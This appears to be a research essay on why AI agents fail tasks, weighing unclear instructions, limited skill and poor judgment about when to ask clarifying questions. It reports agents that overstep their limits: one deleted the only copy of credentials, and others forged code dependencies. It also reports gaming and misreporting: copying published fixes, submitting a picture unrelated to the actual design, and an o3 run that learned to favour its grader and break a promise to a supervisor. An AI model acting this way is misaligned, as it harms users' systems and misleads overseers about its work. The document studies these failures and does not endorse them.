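However, unstated requirements probably didn't cause most of the failures in 2025. Even if all 141 of those tasks had been impossible, they made up only 19% of the public set, and models were failing more than 55% of the time. Skill still matters on the repaired tasks. Claude Haiku 5.5 solves 87.2% of the full set and 52.9% of the harder group, with the same instructions that Opus 5 gets. As models improve, they fail less often for lack of skill, and faulty tasks account for a larger share of the remaining failures.

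Other coding benchmarks have similar gaps. *TestJack* (2026) classifies 29 of the 113 prompts in the DeepSWE benchmark as underspecified, because they omit a requirement that most otherwise successful models skip. Skipping the requirement lowers a model's score only if the tests check for it. In the two cases *TestJack* examines in detail, every run passed the official tests anyway.

### Unstated standards in long briefs

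A long brief can also leave out how good the work has to be. Mazeika and colleagues first tried scoring projects against detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still look unprofessional, so they asked evaluators to judge the work as a whole. This is probably fairer to clients, but agents must then meet standards the brief may not spell out. Some of the 45.6% of deliverables with poor quality may have failed for this reason.

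Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that people often clarify a job through discussion, while the agent gets one fixed prompt. They add that little is known about how evaluators take on a client's perspective. But professionals are expected to know the standards of their trade without being told, so an agent that doesn't know them lacks part of the skill. Unstated standards also can't explain failures such as an empty file.

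The harness also accounts for some of the low scores. Brand and Burnham report that agents in the first evaluations had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By July 2026, the Center for AI Safety was allowing up to 24 hours and providing more than 30 professional applications. Part of the rise in scores since 2025 probably comes from this additional time and software.

### Skilled agents that overstep

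Model limits can cause an agent to overstep, such as when it gets a date filter wrong and deletes this week's backups. But they don't explain why a capable agent completes its task and also does something it shouldn't. Claude Code, for example, completed the tidying task it was given but also deleted the only copy of a system's credentials.

Dan and colleagues found that some agents used considerable skill to avoid doing the work. With internet access, one leading model copied published solutions from the code-sharing site GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. Only 237 of those successes held up after the researchers blocked the site. Without internet access, some agents altered the stored copies of outside code that a program relied on, or supplied a forged version. Neither change appeared in the work they submitted. Copying a published fix may be acceptable in ordinary programming if nobody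 has ruled it out, but a request to fix a program hardly permits forging one of its components.

In a Remote Labor Index project, the client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 made a malformed 3D model, then used an image generator to produce an attractive picture that was not based on that model. Limited skill explains the malformed 3D model but not the picture, because the agent could have submitted a poor image of its actual design or told the client that it couldn't produce a good one.

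## The view that poor judgment about when to ask is the main cause

On the view that poor judgment is the main cause, the agent had the skill to do the job and could have obtained the missing information, but it guessed or continued without it. The agent that picked one of the two backup folders could have asked the administrator with a single message. Trinh and colleagues argue that coding agents lack judgment rather than raw capability. The remedy is to train agents to ask and to build harnesses that make asking easy.

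People who hold this view think agents misbehave mainly because they misjudge when to ask for clarification. They don't blame the instructions, because instructions will always have gaps and a good agent is supposed to handle them, as a human contractor does by phoning the client about a vague request. They also don't blame an ordinary lack of skill, because the same agent often succeeds once somebody supplies the missing detail.

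*AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, describes several cases like this. In one, the instruction broke off ungrammatically, a strong sign that something was missing, but Gemini 3 Flash forwarded an email and saved a chart without asking. In another, a user told a Claude Opus model to "clear each one up", referring to three items. The model erased a usage history without establishing what the phrase meant. It asked about the other two items only because it couldn't find them.

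### When a question is worth its cost

Because an agent can't ask about everything, this view needs a standard for good judgment. Suppose the agent's best guess is wrong with probability *p*, a wrong guess costs the principal *L*, and a question costs *c* in time and interruption. Guessing then costs *pL* on average. Asking costs *c*, provided the answer settles the matter. The agent should therefore ask when

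*pL* > *c*

In the backup example, suppose the agent has a 30% chance of picking the wrong folder, losing the billing archive would cost $10,000, and answering a question takes $5 of the administrator's time. Guessing costs $3,000 on average, 600 times as much as asking. The two cost the same when the chance of error is *c*/*L*, or 0.05%, so the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.95% sure it has the right folder.

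Now suppose the administrator also wants a list of the deleted files and hasn't said whether to sort it by name or by date. The agent again has a 30% chance of choosing wrong, but a mistake costs only $1, because the list just has to be sorted again. Guessing costs 30 cents on average and asking costs $5, so the agent should guess, even though it is as unsure as it was in the first case.

For this reason, *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) criticizes agents that ask whenever their confidence falls below a fixed threshold. With a threshold of 80%, an agent that is 70% sure about the sorting would waste time by asking. An agent that is 95% sure about the folder would delete it without asking, at an expected cost of $500.

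Dong and colleagues use a more general rule from decision theory, which they trace to work by Raiffa and Schlaifer in 1961 and Howard in 1966. The value of a question *q* is

VoI(*q*) = Σ P(*y*) *V*(*b*_y) − *V*(*b*)

where *V*(*b*) is the expected value of the best action given the agent's current beliefs *b*, and *b*_y is what the agent would believe after hearing the answer *y*. The sum runs over all possible answers. The agent asks the most valuable question if its value exceeds *c*, and otherwise acts.

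The general rule matters for the backups because the agent can also leave both folders alone. If waiting until tomorrow costs $50 in disk space, waiting is the best choice if the agent doesn't ask, so the question is worth $50 instead of $3,000, which is still more than $5. A vague answer is worth less, and a question the principal can't answer is worth nothing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) emphasizes that timing matters too. A question about which folder to delete has no value after the agent has deleted one.

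Dong and colleagues had language models estimate the probabilities in this rule and tested it on four kinds of task. One was a guessing game in which correctly guessing an animal earned 1 point and correctly guessing a medical diagnosis earned 10. With a penalty of 0.01 points per question, their method scored 14.14, against 11.49 for the best fixed threshold. Across all tasks and penalties, it matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 comparisons. However, the method takes the value of each outcome and the penalty for each question as given, whereas the administrator's agent would have to estimate both.

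Following the rule also doesn't give an agent permission to act. If the administrator has ruled out removing locks, an agent that removes one exceeds its authority, even if the calculation favors removal. The rule works well for choices within the agent's authority. At the limits of that authority, the principal's answer can give the agent new permission as well as information.

### Checking first, and judging one's own uncertainty

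An agent can often find the answer without asking. Suppose that inspecting the two folders costs $1 and, 80% of the time, settles which one the administrator means. Inspecting first and asking only if doubt remains costs $1 plus 20% of $5, or $2 on average, compared with $5 for asking right away. This assumes the agent can tell whether the inspection settled the matter. If the agent is confident afterward but still has a 2% chance of being wrong, the expected loss is $200, so the $5 question is still worth asking.

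Good judgment can also mean guessing in a way that is easy to undo. If the agent moves the chosen folder to a spare disk for a week before deleting it, reversing a wrong choice might cost only $10. With a 30% chance of choosing wrong, the average cost is $3, which is less than the cost of asking.

An agent has to apply the rule to its own estimate of *p*, which can be wrong. If the true chance of error is 30% and the agent estimates 5%, it should still ask about the backups, because 5% of $10,000 is $500. Ordinary overconfidence therefore can't explain why an agent doesn't ask when so much is at stake. It must have missed the second folder, badly underestimated the damage, or not weighed the costs at all. Overconfidence matters more when the stakes are moderate. If restoring the wrong folder cost $50, the agent would put the average cost of guessing at $2.50 instead of $15, and would skip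 a $5 question it should have asked.

Models seem overconfident. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave four leading models of 2025 a set of 4,326 factual questions and stated the scoring in each prompt. In effect, a correct answer scored 1 point, declining to answer scored 0, and a wrong answer lost *L* points. Answering raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*), which is 75% for a penalty of 3 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

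The models declined to answer more often as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by never answering. They may have overestimated their chances of being right or answered despite knowing the odds were poor, and the scores alone don't show which.

### Why training might favor guessing

An earlier paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), compares models to students taking an exam with no penalty for wrong answers. If a grader gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, a model that is only 10% sure scores an average of 0.1 points by guessing and 0 by declining to answer. Any answer with some chance of being right therefore scores better on average than declining.

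"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. One of the nine was SWE-bench, which checks whether an agent's fix to a program passes a set of tests. This kind of grading also gives no credit for asking for clarification.

Benchmarks influence models indirectly, because developers use the scores to choose between versions. The 2026 paper illustrates the problem with a safeguard in which a model answers twice and declines if the answers disagree. With Grok 4, the safeguard lowered accuracy from 49% to 36%, but it raised the average score from 0.02 to 0.21 when wrong answers lost a point. A developer looking only at accuracy would reject the more careful version, and also using right-or-wrong scores as training rewards would reinforce guessing directly.

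How often a model guesses can vary a lot between models that know about equally much. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) compares two of its models on the same set of factual questions:

| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Declined to answer | 52% | 1% |

According to the 2026 paper, the GPT-5 model became the more accurate of the two when the prompts stated how answers would be scored. Its earlier caution was partly a choice about when to answer, which instructions could change.

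This argument needs some care when applied to agents, because the 2025 paper doesn't count missing a user's hidden intention as an error. If a user asks about phones and means landlines, an answer about cellphones isn't wrong under that definition. But a grader that accepts only one reading of a request creates the same incentive to guess.

A bigger difference is that an agent can ask a question and still finish the task. A good question raises the chance of passing if someone replies, so even right-or-wrong grading rewards it indirectly, but a question that nobody answers wastes a step or ends the run. Whether training discourages asking therefore depends on how often the training tasks include someone who can answer, which neither paper measures.

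### Learning to please the grader

A model could pick up a habit of guessing without representing its grader at all. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) investigated something more deliberate called reward-seeking, in which a model adjusts its behavior to what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to detect because a model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows the user whenever the grader rewards what the user wants.

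The researchers therefore trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy then writes code in the style its own documents attribute to the grader, the model is following the grader's preferences over the users'. The researchers first tested the method on models they had trained to please a known party, and it usually identified that party correctly.

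They then applied it to four stages of one reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and a grader's scores determine which behavior to strengthen. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided with the grader more in later stages. When the conflict in the documents was between two other parties, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's behavior changed much less over the run.

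Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and keeping the promise stood in the way of finishing the task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| What the documents said | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|
| The grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | 40% | 87% |
| The grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | 24% | 9% |

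If a model has learned that graders reward finished work, it has a reason to finish instead of asking. The results are therefore relevant to asking, but only indirectly, because the researchers never measured whether the model asked clarifying questions. They also studied a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The promise test is better evidence about overstepping. The limit was explicit and the model had just agreed to it, so poor judgment about when to ask can't explain why it broke the promise.

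### Trying to help and knowing how

An agent could fail to ask because it is trying to help but misjudges the situation, or because it isn't trying to help. *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018) defines an AI as aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or ability, so an assistant that buys apples for someone who prefers oranges is still aligned if it was trying to buy what that person wanted.

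Christiano applies this distinction to asking. An aligned AI would decide whether to ask by considering how important the decision is, how confident it is and how annoying the question would be. These correspond to *L*, *p* and *c* in the rule above. It could still get the decision wrong, for example by not understanding when it may interrupt. Teaching such an agent more about the administrator's preferences would help. The same lesson might teach a reward-seeking agent to ask only when it expects a grader to reward questions. But Christiano acknowledges that it is unclear how to apply words like "motive" to an AI system.

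*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) gives a test that avoids some of this difficulty. Suppose a model does B when the user would prefer A. Chen and colleagues call the model misaligned if it is capable of both doing A and telling when the user wants A and when the user wants B. They count a model as capable if careful prompting or a small amount of further training can bring the behavior out.

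Chen and colleagues tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs. After seeing examples with subtle bugs, Codex wrote worse code than it did after seeing correct examples. The gap was wider for larger models, and an instruction to write correct code helped only a little. Chen and colleagues concluded that Codex could have written better code than it did. They thought it unlikely that the buggy examples had simply confused it, which would be a lack of capability, because its training data contained plenty of poor code.

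An agent that guesses what a request means could have asked instead. Any current language model can write a question, so the result depends on whether it can tell which requests need one. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, tested ten models on 1,000 questions, some of them ambiguous, such as "Who played Annie?", which has different answers for the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. When asked whether each question was ambiguous, most models correctly flagged roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When the models simply had to answer, even the one that asked most often requested clarification only about 5% of the time.

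This looks like a model that can tell when a question is needed but doesn't ask it. But most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so part of their success at spotting ambiguous ones came from a bias toward that answer. Guessing may also have been reasonable, since naming the wrong actress does little harm. The models, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are also old now.

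### Whether judgment is a capability

Noticing that information is missing may itself be a skill. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) points out that an ambiguous request contains its competing readings, whereas missing information leaves no trace in the request. A model that can't tell what is missing won't ask for it or look it up. *Beyond Solving Math Quiz* (2025) notes that psychologists treat a child's ability to spot missing information in a math problem as a sign of intelligence. If agents guess because they don't notice that information is missing, their poor judgment about when to ask is another model limit.

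The full-information condition can't settle this dispute, because supplying the missing detail also removes the need to notice that it's missing. An agent that succeeds in this condition can do the rest of the task, but it may still be unable to recognize when information is missing.

Defenders of the view can reply that a model can notice a problem without asking about it, since Trinh and colleagues saw Claude Opus 4.6 recognize that it was stuck and submit its work anyway. Noticing a problem may also be a different ability from doing the task well. OpenAI argues that judging one's own confidence takes much less computation than being accurate. A small model that knows no Māori can easily say so, while a model that knows some has to work out how confident to be.

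Part of the dispute is about how to describe the effect of training. For example, the ordinary model that Tamkin and colleagues trained learned to handle ambiguity much better from a few hundred examples. By the standard of Chen and colleagues, the model probably had the capability already and the training brought it out. A critic could equally say the training taught it a new skill. For a developer, it matters more that a small amount of training was enough.

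An experiment could separate a lack of noticing from a reluctance to ask. Researchers would give an agent pairs of tasks that are identical except that one lacks an important detail, with a user ready to answer. They would run every task normally, then again after telling the agent what mistakes and questions cost, but not whether anything was missing. Here are some invented results:

| | Asks when a detail is missing | Asks when nothing is missing |
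|---|---|---|
| Normal run | 10% | 2% |
| Costs stated, first possible result | 80% | 5% |
| Costs stated, second possible result | 80% | 75% |

The first result would support the view that judgment is the problem, provided the questions were about the missing detail, because the agent could tell the tasks apart and needed only a reason to ask. The second would point to model limits, because the agent asked more on all tasks and could barely tell which ones lacked a detail. If stating the consequences changed nothing, the agent might be unable to notice missing details, or it might have a habit too strong for a prompt to change. Researchers could then ask the agent which tasks lacked a detail. If it could identify them, the habit would be the better explanation.

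## What counts of agent failures show

Unclear instructions, limited skill and poor judgment each cause some failures. To find out how many, several research groups have read the traces of failed runs and counted what went wrong. The share of failures they seem to attribute to unclear requests ranges from zero to more than 40%. Much of that spread comes from the choice of tasks and from labels that don't mean what their names suggest.

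### From a trace to a label

The root-cause shares given above for retail and cloud-incident tasks come from Barke and colleagues, who collected 170 failed runs. Annotators read each trace step by step and noted every point where the agent failed to make progress, including errors it later recovered from. They then assigned one of nine labels to the critical failure, the earliest error from which the run never recovered. Annotation took 20 to 24 minutes per run.

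The diagnosis can change depending on which step is blamed for the failure. In one run, a team of agents needed a PDF that its web-browsing agent could not access. An earlier dataset lists this error, at step 3, as the cause of the failure. But the coordinating agent recovered by passing the job to a file-reading agent, which downloaded a file and later tried to open a different one that did not exist. Barke and colleagues blame the invented file, at step 33.

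Researchers then check whether different people assign the same labels. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck. If two raters agree on a share *p*ₒ of the runs, and would agree on a share *p*ₑ by chance, then

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Raters who agree on 90% of runs when chance would give 20% have a kappa of 0.875. Barke and colleagues got an average kappa of 0.89 on 30 runs that three people labeled independently. That is very high, but it only means that the raters applied the definitions in the same way. People can agree that an agent disobeyed its instructions without knowing why.

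Because reading traces is slow, larger studies have language models do the labeling. *MAESTRO* (2026) reports that models given the same inputs and definitions can disagree about why a run failed. Models may also be especially bad at spotting unclear requests. Barke and colleagues' annotators blamed an underspecified request for 13 of the 39 retail failures. An automated judge using the annotators' checklist labeled each of those 13 runs three times and never gave the right label.

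### What "specification issues" contain

Much of this research uses a set of 14 failure types called MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) developed it in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* from 150 traces of agent teams, in which several agents divide up a job. Agreement between their raters, measured by kappa, was 0.88. A language model then labeled a larger collection, for a total of 1,642 traces from seven systems. The public dataset, *MAD*, records whether each of the 14 types occurred in each run, so one run can have several marks. The percentages that Cemri and colleagues report add up to 100, so they are shares of all marks, not of failed runs.

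An early version of MAST sorted the types into three groups. According to *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), "specification issues" made up 41.77% of failures, "inter-agent misalignment" 36.94% and "task verification" 21.30%. Anyone who reads only the headings could conclude that badly specified tasks cause four failures in ten. The final version calls the first group "system design issues", which is a better name. It makes up 44.2% of all marks:

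| Failure type | Share of all marks |
|---|---|
| Repeating finished steps | 15.7% |
| Not recognizing when to stop | 12.4% |
| Disobeying the task | 11.8% |
| Losing the conversation history | 2.8% |
| Disobeying an assigned role | 1.5% |

None of these types requires an unclear task. Disobeying the task almost requires a clear one, since a rater has to find a requirement before deciding that the agent broke it. Cemri and colleagues give the example of ChatDev, a team of agents that imitates a software company. When asked for a standard Wordle game with a daily word, ChatDev wrote one with a fixed list of words, which the request arguably allowed. The researchers then asked for a new random word each day and no fixed word bank, but ChatDev used a fixed list again.

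Cemri and colleagues name three possible sources of such disobedience: the design of the agent team, a poor prompt, and the limits of the model. They attribute the Wordle case to bad design, though a weak model would explain it just as well. They also ran two open models on programming tasks in MetaGPT, another system that simulates a software company. The automated annotator marked disobedience 12 times for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and 94 times for the much smaller CodeLlama-7b. Unclear prompts can hardly explain a gap that size, so this result points more clearly to the limits of the model.

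The MAST type closest to a judgment failure is failing to ask for clarification, at 6.8% of marks. But in a team of agents, an agent often has to ask another agent rather than the user. In one of the seven systems, a supervising agent holds the user's passwords and contact details, and the specialist agents have to ask it for them. A specialist that guesses an email address has failed to ask, even though the user's request may have been clear.

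*Think Locally, Explain Globally* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2026) also reports 11.8% for disobeying the task and 6.8% for failing to ask, and describes these as rates in its own traces of agents diagnosing computer faults. All 14 of its percentages match those of Cemri and colleagues, apart from rounding. Different agents doing different work would almost certainly not produce identical figures, so these probably repeat the original count and shouldn't be treated as a second measurement.

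### Marks on runs that succeeded

A type of error can be common without causing many failures. Cemri and colleagues compared successful and failed runs and found that in MetaGPT, disobeying the task occurred in 33.3% of successful runs and 16.7% of failed ones. Failing to ask for clarification was also more common in successful runs, at 8.3% against 5.6% in MetaGPT and 10% against 5% in ChatDev. Judging by the percentages, there were only about 30 runs per system, so some of these differences may reflect a single run. Still, they give no evidence that failing to ask caused the failures, possibly because an agent that doesn't ask may guess right.

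Sebin, Jha and colleagues (2026), in *IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail*, applied MAST to 310 traces from ITBench, a benchmark in which agents investigate outages in cloud systems. They ran three models in the same harness. The last column below gives the share of failed and successful runs in which the agent wrongly confirmed its own answer. Those figures come from Jha and colleagues, who studied the same three models on the same benchmark.

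| Model | Runs | Root causes found, on average | Failure types per failed run | Wrong confirmation, failed / successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 75.5% | 2.6 | 66% / 14% |
| Kimi K2 | 105 | 28.6% | 4.7 | 83% / 43% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 105 | 12.4% | 5.3 | 94% / 50% |

Sebin and colleagues call wrong confirmation the strongest predictor of failure. I'd be careful with that claim, because an agent that submits a wrong diagnosis has almost by definition checked it badly, so the label partly restates the failure. Agents that disobeyed instructions, such as the required order of steps, often still found the right cause. Over 90% of Kimi K2's successful runs included repeated steps, and looking at the same measurement twice can be sensible in this kind of work.

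Unclear instructions played little part in these runs. The prompt that Jha and colleagues publish names the folders to read, sets out six phases of investigation and specifies the format of the answer. Their agent works from saved data and may output only its diagnosis, so it cannot ask questions. Sebin and colleagues describe failing to ask as a major cause of failure for smaller models, but the model families they name, Granite and Llama, are not among the three in the 310 traces.

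### Information that nobody supplied

Barke and colleagues' labels come closer to separating an unclear request from a misread one. Their checklist has one label for agents that misunderstood the user's goal despite having the necessary information, and another for agents that lacked a specific detail, such as a date or an account number. To use the second label, the annotator must confirm that the detail appears nowhere in the user's messages, the context or the results of the agent's tools. Across all 170 runs, misunderstood goals account for 13 failures (8%) and underspecified requests for 21 (12%).

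However, the checklist's last question for an underspecified request is whether the agent went ahead without the information or did not ask for it when needed, so the label also covers agents that should have asked. In the retail tasks, which supplied 13 of the 21 cases, the agent converses with a simulated customer, who could perhaps have provided the missing detail in one reply. Those 13 failures could therefore be evidence for either unclear instructions or poor judgment as the main cause, and the count can't separate the two. Trinh and colleagues, who analyzed 3,600 failed runs, were better able to separate them because they knew which details each task was missing.

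Barke and colleagues also labeled 45 runs from older collections, including 35 from MAST's. None was labeled as having an underspecified request. A third failed because an agent didn't follow its instructions or plan, and another third because an agent misread a tool's output. The sample is small, but if "specification issues" had meant unclear tasks, at least a few of these runs should have been labeled as underspecified.

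### The agent or its surroundings

Barke and colleagues' labels allow a rough division of responsibility, although the researchers don't make one themselves. In 73% of the 170 runs, the critical failure was something the agent did, such as misreading a result, inventing a fact or ignoring its plan. Underspecified requests accounted for 12%. Tools and surroundings accounted for another 14%, including missing tools, outages, and websites or safety policies that blocked the agent. Their share was 30% in the open-ended web and file tasks. This division has no separate category for the harness, so if the harness caused an error by dropping part of the history, that error may be counted as the agent's.

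*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) explicitly assigns responsibility for failures. It draws on 397 failure records from research papers and 1,196 episodes from issues and code changes in 229 GitHub projects. The paper holds an agent responsible if its call to an outside service fails because it made up an argument, but not if the call was valid and the service was down. If the service returned garbled data and the agent failed to check it, both may share the responsibility.

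The agent was responsible for 51.7% of the GitHub episodes, outside causes for 47.5%, and a mix of the two for 0.8%. The most common type was the failure of an outside tool or service, at 26.3%, compared with 14.9% for an agent misusing a tool. Among the records from papers, the agent was responsible for about 68%, but people have checked only a sample of those labels, and Li and colleagues advise against comparing the two splits. The mixed share is probably small partly because the rules require annotators to pick a primary source wherever the evidence supports one. Agreement on responsibility was lower than in the other studies, with a kappa of 0.71 on 150 GitHub episodes. This seems natural, since deciding who is to blame takes more interpretation than deciding whether an agent repeated a step.

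Li and colleagues do not report a separate share of failures caused by users. The closest type is badly formatted input, a different problem from a vague request, which accounts for 5.4% of GitHub episodes. They also record the stage at which each failure arose, which in 77.3% of the GitHub episodes was while the agent was carrying out its steps. Subtracting the shares for the other stages they report shows that at most 11% arose while the agent was interpreting its goal.

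That low figure is weak evidence of how often people write unclear requests. Developers use GitHub to report broken software, and an outage leaves an error message that anyone can paste into a report. Someone whose vague request produced the wrong spreadsheet has less reason to file a report. Failures of outside tools make up 26.3% of the GitHub episodes but 2.8% of the records from papers, while planning failures make up 0.7% and 8.1%, respectively. Li and colleagues warn that neither set of percentages is an estimate of how common failures are in practice.

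### What would count as underspecification

| Study | Closest label | Share | What else it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues, early version | Specification issues | 41.8% of failures | Clear instructions disobeyed, repeated steps, lost history |
| Cemri and colleagues, final version | Failing to ask for clarification | 6.8% of marks | Questions an agent should have put to another agent |
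| Sebin and colleagues | Failing to ask for clarification | No overall share given | Agents with nobody to ask |
| Barke and colleagues | Underspecified user intent | 12% of failed runs, from 0% to 33% by task set | Agents that could have asked the user |
| Li and colleagues | Badly formatted input | 5.4% of GitHub episodes | Input in the wrong form, however clear the request |

Only Barke and colleagues use a label that requires a detail to be missing from everything the agent had seen. If I had to pick one number from this table for unclear requests, I would pick their 12%, though some of those agents could have asked for the missing detail.

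These counts are even less informative about overstepping. Barke and colleagues sampled only failed runs, which excludes any agent that finishes its job but also deletes somebody's credentials. Within those runs, their label for not following instructions doesn't distinguish skipped steps from unauthorized extra ones. MAST's only label for exceeding one's authority is the small one for disobeying an assigned role. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) adds that some MAST labels change meaning when agents serve different principals, because the same act can be loyal to one principal and a failure toward another. For instance, MAST classifies withholding information from other agents as a failure, but an agent negotiating for a buyer should probably not reveal the buyer's highest price.

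### Failures that belong to the test

Trace studies usually include a run because it failed an automatic test, and sometimes the test is wrong. SWE-bench is the best-documented case. Its tasks come from GitHub issues, where developers describe problems to people who already know the project. The agent gets the issue and the code, but the tests come from the fix that the developers eventually accepted, often after more discussion that the agent doesn't see.

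When an instruction omits a detail that the tests check, the tests may reject a reasonable fix, as they did in SWE-Bench Pro with fixes that reported "Sample.app" instead of "Sample". The benchmark then records an unsolved task. If the run is included in a trace study, an annotator who compares it with the accepted fix may mark it as disobeying the task or as badly checked work. The omission is then counted as a model failure, even though everyone involved acted reasonably.

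In 2024, OpenAI had 93 software developers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three developers rating each task (*Introducing SWE-bench Verified*). They flagged 38.3% of tasks for underspecified descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. OpenAI used the most severe of the three ratings, so both figures are probably on the high side. It filtered out 68.3% of the tasks and released 500 of the others as SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o solved 33.2% of these, compared with 16% of the original benchmark. OpenAI found that scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the gain didn't come only from dropping hard tasks.

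The screening still missed many faulty tasks. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, partly because of an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently. The audit found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests accepted only one way of writing the fix, and others checked for behavior that was not in the description. In a task from Pylint, a program that checks code for errors, the tests call a function by a name that appears nowhere in the description. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with, but the 82 tasks mean that at least 16% of the full set had such faults.

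OpenAI's other reason was that some of the tasks and their solutions had appeared in models' training data. A model that has memorized the accepted fix can supply the function name that the description leaves out, and so pass a test that a more skilled model that hasn't memorized the fix would fail.

Tests can also be too lenient. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, which also supplied the retail tasks above. In the tasks it passes, the correct outcome is to leave the bookings unchanged, for example because the airline's policy rules out the change the customer wants. An agent that does nothing because it didn't understand the request gets the same credit as one that understood it and rightly refused. Studies of failures miss the first agent's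 run because it counts as a pass. Zhu and colleagues estimate that flaws of both sorts can distort an agent's measured performance by up to 100% in relative terms.

### From a label to a remedy

Even a correct failure label describes where a run went wrong, which may not be where a change would have helped. To find that out, researchers have to change one thing and run the task again. Cemri and colleagues tested changes to ChatDev while keeping the user's requests and the model the same. The original setup succeeded on 25% of 32 programming tasks. Success rose to 34.4% with rewritten role descriptions for the agents, and to 40.6% when work was sent back until a senior agent approved it. These gains amount to only three and five more working programs, so they are weak evidence that the changes helped.

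Jha and colleagues got a much larger effect on ITBench. They built a harness in which an ordinary program selects which part of the cloud system to examine next and keeps track of the findings, while the model judges one part at a time. They also tried describing the same procedure in a prompt and letting the model manage the investigation. The table gives each model's score for identifying the root causes correctly in at least two of three runs, across 35 incidents. They did not report a prompt-only score for GPT-OSS-120B.

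| Model | Ordinary harness | Procedure in the prompt | Procedure in the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 11.4% | 2.9% | 88.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.3% | 0% | 94.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 5.7% | not reported | 88.6% |

In traces from the ordinary harness, agents repeat themselves, abandon their plans and confirm wrong answers. These failures are in a sense limits of the model, since Gemini 3 Flash did far better than GPT-OSS-120B with the same instructions. But the new harness cut the gap between those two models from 69 percentage points to 6, while more detailed instructions made the results worse. A rater could not have predicted from the failure labels that the harness was the best thing to change.

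Li and colleagues found something similar on a small scale. They inspected 50 episodes in which an agent was carrying out actions, and 17 had a visible fix. They attributed ten of those 17 to something outside the agent, and in all ten developers made the repair outside the agent. They attributed the other seven to the agent itself. Developers repaired the agent in four of these and changed the configuration, the surrounding framework or the documentation in the other three.

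The shares also depend on which tasks the researchers chose. Cemri and colleagues ran the same agents and the same model on different sets of questions, and found 0.53 system design failures per run on grade-school math and 1.19 on olympiad problems. Barke and colleagues' 12% for underspecified requests is an average over four sets of tasks in roughly equal numbers, and would be 6% without the retail runs. A company that wants to know how many of its agents' failures come from unclear requests would have to label a sample of those failures, then rerun the ones labeled unclear with the missing details added to see which succeed.

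## Whether supplying missing information repairs the failure

Researchers usually remove information from a task that agents can solve, rather than add details to a vague request. Like Trinh and colleagues, they then compare how agents do with the full instructions, with incomplete instructions, and with incomplete instructions plus someone to ask.

### What each comparison measures

Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, removed information from software issues and gave 250 of them to a coding agent that ran on Seed OSS 36B, an open model. The agent solved 41.6% with the full issue and 22.4% with the gap. It solved 35.6% when GPT-5 first put questions to a simulated user and passed on the answers. These three scores yield four quantities:

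| Comparison | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Full issue minus gap | Harm from the gap | 19.2 points |
| Gap with questions minus gap alone | Recovery through questions | 13.2 points |
| Full issue minus gap with questions | Harm that questions didn't repair | 6.0 points |
| 100% minus full issue | Failures despite full information | 58.4 points |

Missing information can still cause harm if the agent doesn't ask about it, asks a poor question, or uses the answer poorly. Most failures despite full information come from capability limits. Some probably reflect faulty tests, since these issues come from SWE-bench Verified.

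Asking questions recovered 69% of the score the agent lost to missing information. With questions, the agent reached 86% of its full-information score, but that figure overstates the benefit of asking because the agent reached 54% without any questions. Limited skill was the bigger problem for this agent. Removing information from every issue added only one failure for every three that occurred even with full information.

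### Software issues cut down to a summary

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested six models on all 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-4o rewrote each issue as a summary that kept the technical terms but was meant to be too abstract for an agent to solve the problem. On average, the summaries contained about 18% of the original words.

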